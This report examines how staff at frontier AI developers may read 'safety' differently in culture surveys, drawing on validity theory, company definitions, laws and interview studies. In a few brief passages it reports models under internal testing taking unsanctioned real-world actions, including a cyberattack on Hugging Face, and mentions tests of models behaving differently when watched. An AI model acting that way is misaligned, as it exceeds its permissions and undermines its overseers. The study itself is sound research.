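# What employees of AI companies mean by "safety" when they answer safety culture surveys

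## From a survey item about safety to an answer

In a safety culture survey, an organisation's staff rate statements, called items, about how the organisation deals with danger. One item is "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes", which a nurse or doctor in an intensive care unit rates on a five-point scale from "Disagree Strongly" to "Agree Strongly". *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) describes the hospital survey that includes this item and reports answers from 10,843 staff in 203 clinical areas. The survey derives from a questionnaire for airline crews, which researchers wrote after finding that most airline accidents came from breakdowns in things like teamwork and speaking up.

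Regulators and researchers now propose similar surveys for frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On a hospital ward, "safety" mostly concerns harm to patients, and on a building site it concerns injuries. But an employee of an AI company may think of offensive outputs, software that breaks, criminals using a model, or an AI system that escapes human control. Two employees can therefore give the same answer to a survey question while interpreting "safety" differently.

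### Culture, climate and the demand for scores

Safety culture is an organisation's shared values and habits about safety. Safety climate is the part of it that surveys capture, which is the staff's shared perceptions of how much priority safety gets. Sexton and colleagues prefer "climate" for questionnaire results because a survey generally cannot measure behaviour, values or competence. The idea of safety climate goes back to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who defined it as "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environments" (quoted in Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues, 2020, *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*). "Molar" here means broad or overall. Many writers use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, and people usually call the questionnaires safety culture surveys even though they measure climate.

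The word "share" is important in that definition. Later researchers called a climate strong or weak depending on how much staff agree about the organisation's commitment to safety. But staff who give the same answer agree about the company only if they have the same kind of safety in mind.

Managers like climate scores because they can be collected before an accident happens. Accident counts cover only past events, and as Lestari and colleagues point out, they also make a firm that records every incident look worse than a careless one. Hospitals use climate scores to compare their units and decide where to intervene.

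Outsiders have a different reason to want a good survey, because most of what they hear from inside AI companies comes from people who chose to speak. In October 2026 David Robinson, a former safety worker at OpenAI, criticised the company's culture in an essay and argued for measures similar to nuclear standards, according to KLVI AM 560's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A month later staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management of putting the technology race above safety, according to an Axios story retold in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Fortune (2026) linked mounting concern about severe risks to a July letter from more than 1,300 frontier lab employees. A good survey could also show what their colleagues who did not sign the letter think.

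Some proposals would use safety culture surveys to help assess AI companies. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating high-risk AI, suggests that developers might have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score high enough on an independent assessment. The assessment would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear facilities, which combine staff surveys with interviews, on-site observation and a review of past decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, lists anonymous surveys among its examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture. The surveys should show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about "systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. This wording uses "systemic risks", a term defined in EU law,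 instead of "safety" alone, though employees answering a survey may not know the definition.

Existing ratings do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, and one of its 37 indicators is reporting culture, but the companies themselves answer the survey behind it, not individual employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's published framework 50 percent for risk culture and noted that it was the only framework to mention surveys of employees. However, the passage it quotes is about asking staff to forecast capability gains and benchmark results, which they could do very well even at a reckless company.

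### What a score has to support

Whether a climate score deserves weight depends on its validity, which is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, report broad agreement among theorists that validity is a property of the inferences people draw, not of the questionnaire itself. Calling a survey "validated" therefore means little unless the interpretation it was validated for is also stated. Suppose 80 percent of a company's staff agree that launch dates never compromise safety. The figure may be an accurate count of responses, but separate evidence is needed to interpret it as showing that four in five employees believe the company would not accept catastrophic risk for the sake of speed.

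In the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, three American associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists distinguish five sources of such support:

- Test content: specialists judge whether the items cover the thing measured and leave out what does not belong.
- Response processes: researchers check whether respondents understand and answer the items in the way the interpretation assumes.
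- Internal structure: analysts check whether answers to different items hang together in the pattern that theory predicts.
- Relations to other variables: analysts compare the scores with outside measures, such as accident rates.
- Consequences of testing: evaluators look at what the use of the scores brings about, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in the measure.

A response process is the series of mental steps by which a person understands an item, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and picks an answer. Ercikan and Pellegrino (2017), in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, argue that evidence about these steps cannot replace other kinds of evidence or be replaced by them. They write about educational tests, but the argument also applies to staff surveys. A panel of AI safety specialists might unanimously approve an item because they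 all read "safety" in a specialist sense that nobody in the sales department shares. Checking internal structure, or how answers to different items relate, is little better at revealing such differences. If a respondent takes "safety" to mean content moderation in all ten items of a survey, her answers will be consistent with one another. If her colleagues are equally consistent in their own understandings of the word, the survey as a whole will look reliable. Sexton and colleagues found a high reliability of 0.90 for their hospital questionnaire, and an AI company could get the same figure from staff who understood "safety" in four different ways.

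Comparing survey scores with outcomes might expose the problem, and this is easier for hospitals and building sites. In a group of Michigan intensive care units, those with the highest scores on the hospital questionnaire later had the lowest rates of bloodstream infection, though Sexton and colleagues reported this from a personal communication and did not analyse it themselves. A mismatch between scores and outcomes can be just as informative. Lestari and colleagues surveyed 311 construction workers in Indonesia and found an average climate score of 4.45 on a six-point scale, close to the 4.50 found earlier in the Australian industry, which had a much better safety record. They could see that this needed explaining because construction accidents are common enough to give an industry a safety record. They suggested that the worst problems might lie at smaller contractors outside their sample.

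Catastrophes from AI systems don't provide such a check. If no company has had one, the outcome is the same for all of them, and the correlation between scores and outcomes is undefined. Waiting may not help much. If nine companies each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, a figure assumed only for illustration, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 0.99 to the power of 90, or about 40 percent. The chance of exactly one would be about 37 percent. One catastrophe would not be enough to rank nine companies, and it would already have harmed people the survey was meant to protect.

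Near misses are a partial substitute for accident data. Fortune reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI have taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure. Such cases are still few, and as with accident statistics, the count depends on what companies detect and disclose. Outages and moderation errors are much more frequent. An analyst might well find that climate scores track them and conclude that the survey works, but this would show only that it works for outages and moderation errors. For the rarest and worst outcomes, analysts have to rely largely on evidence of how staff understood the items, where in other fields they could use accident data.

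### One item, four employees

One possible survey item is "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here", with the five answer options of the hospital survey. Older industries have a similar worry, and one of the Indonesian construction workers wrote that production and progress were no reason to neglect health and safety. Staff at a frontier AI developer can read "safety" in this item in at least four ways.

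"Safety" can mean content moderation, which is keeping offensive, illegal or otherwise disallowed material out of a model's outputs. It can mean product reliability, which is making sure a product works as it should, without false statements, data leaks or breakdowns. It can mean misuse prevention, which is stopping people from using a model to do serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons work. It can also mean avoiding catastrophic misalignment, which is preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

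A company can deserve different marks on different readings of "safety". The Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. The Chinese developer Z.ai got a C- and an F. The current harms domain includes safety benchmarks, user privacy and watermarking. These grades come from outsiders, and the domains don't exactly match the four readings, but an employee who knew her company well could reasonably be content about one kind of safety and alarmed about another.

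Four employees of an invented company open the survey: a content policy specialist, a product engineer, a misuse investigator and an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. The psychologist Roger Tourangeau proposed in 1984 that answering a question takes four steps: comprehension, recall, judgement and the choice of an answer. Ryan, Gannon-Slater and Culbertson (2012) describe the same steps in *Improving Survey Methods with Cognitive Interviews in Small- and Medium-scale Evaluations*, but warn that in practice people return to earlier steps and the steps overlap.

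In comprehension, a respondent works out what the item is about and connects its key words with concepts. Each of the four takes "safety" in the sense that comes up in their daily work, which is one of several possible sources of a reading. None of them notices making a choice, because the reading feels like the plain meaning of the word. A comment box inviting complaints about unclear questions would therefore probably stay empty. Respondents in a hurry can also make a simpler error, missing the "not" and answering the opposite question.

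What respondents recall depends on how they understood the item, because its wording cues memory. The content policy specialist remembers the company holding back an image feature for nine days while her team repaired filters that had let through sexual material. The product engineer remembers his manager cancelling a release the evening before it was due, to fix a bug that showed users the titles of other people's conversations. The misuse investigator remembers asking for identity checks on everyone who wanted access to a tool that writes and runs code. The company launched it on the planned day with checks on only the heaviest users. The alignment researcher remembers an experiment on whether the new model behaved differently when it suspected it was being tested. The experiment was half finished on launch day, and the company launched the model anyway.

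A 2022 survey suggests how much a few added words in a question can matter. The research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or do comparable damage, and the typical answer was 5 percent. When the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI systems, the typical answer was 10 percent, Fortune reports. Yet a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. A plausible explanation is that the longer wording reminded respondents of a danger that the general question had not brought to mind.

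To form a judgement, respondents weigh what they remember. The specialist counts the nine-day delay in the company's favour, but she approves only partly because another feature went out with weak filters in several smaller languages. The engineer weighs one cancelled release against a few rushed ones and decides that the serious case should count most. The investigator had wanted stricter checks, but she has come to see the arrangement as a reasonable compromise because her team watches the accounts closely and nothing bad has happened. The alignment researcher thinks the unfinished experiment mattered little because he believes this model was too weak to do large-scale damage, though he would not say the same about the next model.

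Finally, respondents fit their judgement to the options offered. The specialist, the engineer and the investigator tick "Agree Slightly". The alignment researcher leans towards "Disagree Slightly", but his team has only five members and the company reports results by team, so he ticks "Agree Slightly" as well. Ryan and colleagues call this adjustment editing, in which people change an answer to match their earlier ones or to make themselves look better. They say anonymity reduces editing but does not eliminate it. They also describe satisficing, in which respondents save effort by reading an item superficially or cutting their judgement short. The engineer, with forty items still to go, may have done some of that too.

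The four respondents ticked the same box, but one was thinking of a delay over sexual images, another of a cancelled release, a third of a compromise on identity checks, and the fourth of an experiment that nobody finished. Only one of these answers is relevant to a board member who wants to know about catastrophic misalignment, and the person who gave it was inclined to disagree with the survey item.

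Even if everyone agreed on what "safety" means, two other parts of the sentence would still be ambiguous. "Compromised" can mean that the company lowered a standard it had set for itself. In that sense, the alignment researcher has little to object to, because nobody had written down what his experiment must show before a launch. It can also mean that the company gave up any amount of safety to save time, which is true of nearly every launch, because another week of testing would usually find something. A misuse investigator also uses the word every day in its computer security sense, where a compromised system is one that an intruder has broken into.

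"Here" doesn't specify whom or what the item is about. The specialist may answer for her own team and the researcher for the executives who set the date. In the hospital survey, Sexton and colleagues adapted the wording to each setting, with "In this ICU" in one version and "In the ORs here" in another, and their results suggest why the choice of unit matters. Overall, one respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some clinical areas to half in others. A nurse in a unit where speaking up was difficult could truthfully give one answer for her unit and another for the hospital.

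"Launch" is also ambiguous, because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it to the public, and an alignment researcher may think the earlier date is the one that matters. Even without that ambiguity, four readings of "safety", three senses of "compromised" and three referents (team, company, leadership) give 36 versions of a nine-word item.

### How much of this anyone has observed

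The four employees are invented, and there is little direct evidence of how real frontier lab staff understand such items. The obvious way to get it is through cognitive interviews, in which people answer survey items and explain how they understood them and arrived at their answers. As of December 2026, a web search for such a study with frontier lab staff and two preprint searches for surveys of safety culture at the labs turned up no published study of this kind. Companies may have run some privately.

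The closest current effort is an anonymous survey by AIWI, an independent nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report and does not intend to rank companies. The survey includes a step called "cognitive validation", which uses trivia questions that only insiders could answer to screen out impostors. This step does not check what respondents mean by a concern. Participants can also book a conversation with AIWI, which could in principle ask them what they mean.

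Headlines about survey results can easily obscure what respondents meant by "safety." In October 2026, the trade site Tech.co reported a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In the survey, 82 percent said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The headline mentions only safety. The 82 percent would include both an engineer who once kept quiet about a chatbot's error rate and anyone who hid a fear of losing control of a model, with no way to tell them apart from the figure.

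Some surveys define their terms before presenting any items. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed a group that included staff of labs working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined "AGI", "AGI labs" and "AGI safety and governance practices" before presenting its 50 statements. This leaves less room for different readings, but response process evidence is again needed to show whether respondents kept the definitions in mind.

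Such evidence is scarce in most fields. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8 percent of papers on validity had studied response processes, and their own search of the literature from 1999 onwards found just 63 studies. In medicine, one count put the share at 14 percent of validation studies. When researchers have looked, they have sometimes found what the launch-date example suggests. Castillo and Padilla assumed that people who live alone and people who live with others go through the same mental steps when they answer items on a family support scale, but their cognitive interviews did not support this. Living arrangements differ greatly from job roles at an AI company, and the finding does not indicate how many employees hold each reading of "safety", but it shows that an everyday word can prompt different thinking in groups whose scores someone wants to compare.

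## Where the different meanings of safety come from

OpenAI labels posts on its news site with categories such as "Product", "Safety" and "Security". In November 2026, the posts from the previous few weeks labeled "Safety" on OpenAI's *Safety* page included posts about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, new protections for teenagers, the disruption of "false front" operations that used AI, and a revised description of how the company's models should behave. A post on how OpenAI detects misaligned models, which many specialists would consider central to AI safety, was labeled "Security".

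Company documents like this show which meanings of "safety" an employee is likely to come across at work, but not which one she has in mind when she answers a survey. Companies write public pages for customers, regulators and critics, and many staff may never read them. Finding out what employees mean takes interviews and surveys, but job titles, training methods, company documents and laws help explain why colleagues might understand the word differently.

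### Jobs and training

Companies divide safety work differently. At xAI, Norman Mu led a team for post-training and reasoning safety until early 2026, while Vincent Stark was head of product safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Information Security Officer. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's name for its work on the most serious dangers, so an OpenAI employee can work full-time on the risk of biological weapons without having "safety" in their title.

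The use of "safety" to mean content moderation is older than today's AI companies. Social media platforms have long had "trust and safety" departments that remove abusive posts and fraudulent accounts. A policy specialist who moves from one of these platforms to an AI company brings this meaning with her and will find it in use there too. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* describes teaching AI "right from wrong, filtering harmful content and responding with empathy".

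Model training mixes content moderation with misuse prevention. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, then on how to respond to people. In the second stage, "safety training" often means rewarding the model for refusing requests it should not fulfill. The same set of examples can include requests for a racist joke and for a nerve agent recipe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. An engineer who works on refusals may therefore see little reason to distinguish the two kinds of safety, even though a survey analyst would want to.

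The product reliability reading has roots in engineering. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues, shaped the early technical agenda of AI safety. It described its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). This description covers both ordinary malfunctions and misaligned systems, but not a model that works as designed and helps a criminal.

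OpenAI now uses engineering vocabulary for misalignment as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. An engineer and an alignment researcher could both support this proposal, even if the engineer is thinking mainly of systems that break and the researcher of systems that deceive their developers.

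### How three companies define safety

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". On this definition, fixing a data leak and preventing a pandemic are both safety work. The page divides failures into three groups:

- Human misuse includes scams, political censorship and surveillance, as well as malicious attacks on a new scale.
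- Misaligned AI covers systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent. The examples range from an assistant whose actions have bad side effects to a system that undermines human control.
- Societal disruption includes growing inequality and shifts in social norms.

OpenAI's wording has changed over the years. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) named safety and misuse side by side, as if they were separate subjects. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) warned of "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". OpenAI's current list of risks has "misaligned AI" in place of accidents. Employees' vocabularies may therefore depend on when they joined as well as on their job role.

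Employees who have the same danger in mind can still disagree about what makes a company safe. OpenAI writes that it initially held back its GPT-2 model because it expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now expects gradual progress and argues that releasing models helps people learn how to make the next ones safe. If two employees who both worry about catastrophic misalignment are given the survey item "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here", the one with the older view might see an early launch as a compromise, while the one with the newer view might see it as a safety measure.

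Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AGI safety and security divides risks by their cause. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. According to *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the report, the strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment as the most significant severe risks that developers can address. It leaves mistakes to standard safety practice and structural risks to society at large. A product engineer's idea of safety is closest to preventing mistakes, which the report mostly sets aside.

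Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which defines a "broadly safe" model as one that does not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. The constitution covers avoiding harm to other people mostly under other headings, such as ethics. The company used the word more widely in a 2023 essay on AI safety, which discussed how hard it is to control powerful systems and how rapid progress could disrupt jobs and the balance of power.

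If a criminal gets a model to write a convincing phishing email, OpenAI's scheme would class this as a safety failure through human misuse, and DeepMind's would also class it as misuse. In the special sense of "unsafe" used in Anthropic's constitution, the model has done something harmful but not unsafe, because it has not weakened anyone's oversight of AI. Staff at the three companies could describe the same event accurately and still disagree about whether it was a safety failure.

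The boundaries may also become harder to draw. In a talk titled *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that misusing an AI agent will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. From then on, its behaviour could look much like a misaligned agent's. Someone investigating a cyberattack by an AI agent might then be working on misuse prevention, catastrophic misalignment or both, and might not know which until the investigation is over.

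### Severe, catastrophic and systemic risk

Companies and lawmakers often narrow "safety" by naming a level of harm, but they don't agree on the level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* covered "catastrophic risk". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses the term "severe harm" instead, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

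California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk" than OpenAI's framework sets for severe harm. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a model escaped its developer's control and 200 people died as a result, this would be a catastrophe under California law but would fall far short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

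The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The term covers risks from the most advanced general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition has no counterpart to harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations.

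OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both laws together, using "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and Europe's systemic risks. It also uses "severe harm", but here the phrase includes incidents with just over 50 deaths. OpenAI warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Compliance staff may keep these terms apart, but it is unlikely that everyone who fills in a staff survey does.

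The legal terms at least exclude many things, such as offensive jokes and brief outages, which would not normally count as catastrophic or systemic risks. The European code suggests surveying staff about systemic risks. A company that asked about "safety" concerns instead would also collect answers about jokes and outages.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

Researchers disagree about how broad the term should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition they call the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many AI safety researchers would probably agree with this definition, but argue that researchers often act on a narrower one that covers only catastrophic risks from future systems. They use "manifest" for the concept people believe they are using and "operative" for the concept that guides how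 people apply the word.

Their evidence for the gap comes from papers, mission statements and websites, not from a survey of researchers. Still, the distinction is useful for studying survey answers. An alignment researcher might define safety as preventing any harm from AI, but think only of losing control of a model when he rates his company. His definition would express his manifest concept, while his rating would depend on his operative one.

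Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition for two reasons. First, it explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Much of the field's technical work, such as making models resistant to attacks or finding out how they process information, applies to today's systems and to harms of any size, so a definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude a good deal of it. Second, they think the wide definition would reduce harm, because funders and policymakers would judge each project on how much harm it prevents. Under the narrow definition, some useful projects would automatically lose out, and companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

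*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also argues for a broader conception. It warns that if people equate AI safety with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, researchers who approach safety from other directions may stay away. The public may also get a mistaken idea of the field, and people who doubt the predictions of disaster may resist safety measures in general. To show how varied the work already is, the paper reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data on which models fail, which is close to the product reliability reading.

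The search method may explain some of that result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for work on AI with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", so papers on robustness were bound to be numerous, though they kept only papers that stated a need for safe AI. They acknowledge leaving out most preprints and online forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where many people who worry about catastrophe publish. Their database search ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that researchers use "safety" for reliability, but weaker evidence of how common each meaning is, and it was not specifically about employees of AI companies.

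People who reserve the term for catastrophic risk, or put that risk first, also have serious reasons. One is that some failures leave no opportunity to learn from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped found the field, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the most important uncertainty about AI is whether it will cause human extinction. If there is a decent chance of that, MIRI says, developers should wait to build superintelligence until they know how to avoid it. A company can repair a faulty filter after complaints, but nobody could repair anything after an extinction. Calling both problems "safety" may suggest that releasing a system, watching it and improving it will work for both.

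Another reason is that very capable AI may pose a different kind of problem from today's products. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats AI as a "mere tool" that has to do what people intend. He thinks this is fine for now but will fail for sufficiently capable systems, which may act as independent agents. If he is right, success with today's products is weak evidence about the danger that worries him most, and a broad safety score could reassure people for the wrong reasons.

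Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that work on catastrophes would get less attention under their wide definition of safety. They reply that it would get as much as it deserved, since people would compare projects by how much harm they prevent, though they suspect it would not rank above other work. This reply depends on people being able to make the comparison well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that already exist, so a company that funds what it can assess might unintentionally neglect the rarest and worst dangers.

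A survey designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because either definition could work if everyone used the same one. But employees may have strong opinions about it. A researcher who thinks content filters shouldn't be called "safety" might give a company low marks because it keeps announcing new filters as safety work.

### "Everyone's job" at xAI

A public argument about xAI in February 2026 showed how quickly the meaning of safety can shift. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks. One of the cofounders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety efforts. Two days later, Hayden Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* in The Verge quoted anonymous former employees. One said that safety was "a dead org" at the company. Another said that there was no safety at all in the image model or the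 chatbot, and that Musk was pushing for a wilder model "because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* also reports the second employee's remarks.

This is one anonymous person's account of what Musk thinks, and "in a sense" makes it a loose one. Musk gave his own answer on X after Mowshowitz posted some of the quotes there. He wrote "Because everyone's job is safety" and dismissed safety teams as a "fake department" for reassuring outsiders. He also claimed that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, called these claims false, pointing out among other things that Tesla has an Environmental, Health & Safety team and SpaceX has a flight safety team.

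The people in this exchange meant very different things by "safety". The former employees complained mostly about sexual content and missing reviews of a chatbot and an image model. Musk replied by talking about cars and rockets, where safety means that the product doesn't crash. Mowshowitz's Tesla example concerned a kind of team that usually deals with worker injuries and environmental damage. OpenAI lists censorship among the harms that safety work should prevent.

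Musk himself has used the word in other ways. Fortune (2023) recalled posts from 2017 in which he used "AI safety" to refer to a danger on a global scale. In July 2026, he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss "any safety and security issues" with their newest models (Fortune, 2026). He may have changed his mind between these statements, or he may have meant different things by the same word.

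If some employees of a company think of safety as censorship, an analyst could not tell from the score alone whether an employee who rates safety as a low priority is complimenting the company or making a serious accusation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

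### Meanings outside the four readings

Information security, the protection of computer systems and data from intruders, is the field closest to AI safety, and the line between them is drawn in different places. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. But under California's law, a "critical safety incident" can include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, if the theft leads to death or injury. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capabilities, is labelled both "Safety" and "Security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a survey translated into Chinese would need extra words to separate them.

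Governments have also changed what they call safety. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An employee who works with these bodies may now use "security" for things she called "safety" in 2024, so her survey answers could change even if the questions stay the same.

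People disagree more about whether social harms such as bias, loss of privacy and lost income count as safety problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety includes them, and OpenAI lists social tensions and inequality among the things that can go wrong. None of the four readings fully covers these harms. An economist who studies job losses at an AI company might reasonably think of unemployment when she reads a survey item about safety.

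The word also has two meanings that concern the staff themselves. Workplace safety means protection from injury, which matters more to people who build data centres than to people who write code. Psychological safety is a term from research on teams, which Amy Edmondson defined in 1999 as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. Google helped popularise the idea in the technology industry after a study of its own teams found that psychological safety mattered more than any other trait the researchers examined. Surveys of safety culture usually ask about speaking up, so an employee may meet both ideas within a few questions, or even in one sentence, such as "I feel safe raising safety concerns here".

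## What AI developers and researchers say when asked about safety

### Developers who build on existing models

Job titles and company documents only suggest how people might understand "safety". Gao, Zahedi and colleagues asked software developers directly in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). These developers take a finished model, often from the sharing platform Hugging Face, and build it into their own software. The researchers interviewed 18 of them for about an hour each and analysed 16 interviews, because two participants gave no useful responses. They asked a deliberately broad question: "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?"

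The paper quotes three answers, including those of two developers, P4 and P18. P4 understood safety as content moderation and had worked on a project that checked whether a model's responses broke local laws or were "very offensive". P18 understood it as product reliability and thought of privacy, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and whether documents supported the model's responses. P18 gave this reason: "My work mainly focuses around privacy and hallucination".

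P14's answer covered several meanings of "safety". It included users who "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions), people who try to steal data, serious bugs in code copied from a model, racist outputs and hallucinations. Racist outputs belong to content moderation, and bugs and hallucinations to product reliability. Jailbreaking is closest to misuse prevention, though P14 was talking about attacks on a product, not about weapons. If P14 rated how well a company handles "safety", the rating would have to combine several judgements or leave some out. None of the three quoted answers mentioned catastrophic misalignment.

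Gao and colleagues report that the 16 developers they interviewed consistently took "AI safety" to mean preventing concrete, local engineering failures, such as hallucinations, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable behaviour. The researchers therefore used "AI failure" instead of "AI safety" in their research questions. At some point in the interview, 13 developers raised harmful, biased or inappropriate outputs, eight raised data leaks, eight reliability and five malicious use.

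However, the interviewers helped produce this pattern. The study was about immediate technical harms and excluded existential risk. When participants brought up carbon emissions or a superintelligence replacing humans, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. The study therefore can't show how many developers connect AI safety with superintelligence, and its list of concerns has no category for it. The steering probably affected the three quoted answers less, because they came from the beginning of the interviews, but three answers are a small sample.

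The participants also differ from the people a frontier lab would survey. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 13 turned up for an interview, and added five developers from their professional network. Seven of the 16 developers in the analysis worked at large organisations, but the researchers did not recruit any of them as frontier lab staff. Catastrophic misalignment would probably come up more often in interviews at a frontier lab, because alignment researchers there work on the goals a model acquires in training. A developer who adds a chatbot to a banking app can do little about those goals. But frontier labs also employ many product engineers, whose answers might resemble P18's.

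After the interviews, the researchers surveyed 86 other people with experience building AI-based software. Respondents rated the importance of specific failures, so they didn't have to decide what "AI safety" meant. Harmful, biased or inappropriate outputs had come up most often in the interviews, but scored 4.24 out of 5, the second-lowest of eight concerns. The highest score, 4.56, went to problems with the data used to adapt a model, which had come up in only seven interviews. The scores are too close together for the exact order to matter much, but they suggest that what people mention unprompted can differ from what they call important when asked about it.

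### Existential risk in two kinds of question

The form of the question matters even more in surveys about human extinction. In summer 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had recently published AI papers, about three-quarters of whom worked at universities or research organisations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

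In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that malicious use was the most common answer (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk made up 3.4 percent of answers, a share that Karanam writes was about the same in universities and in industry. Karanam sorted most of the answers into these categories.

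The 3 percent figure covers only existential risk, which is narrower than the catastrophic misalignment reading. Another 4.0 percent of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0 percent about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0 percent about humans losing their agency. With existential risk, these categories add up to 10.4 percent. The share of answers that fit the catastrophic misalignment reading is probably lower, since some answers may be in more than one category and not all concern catastrophe.

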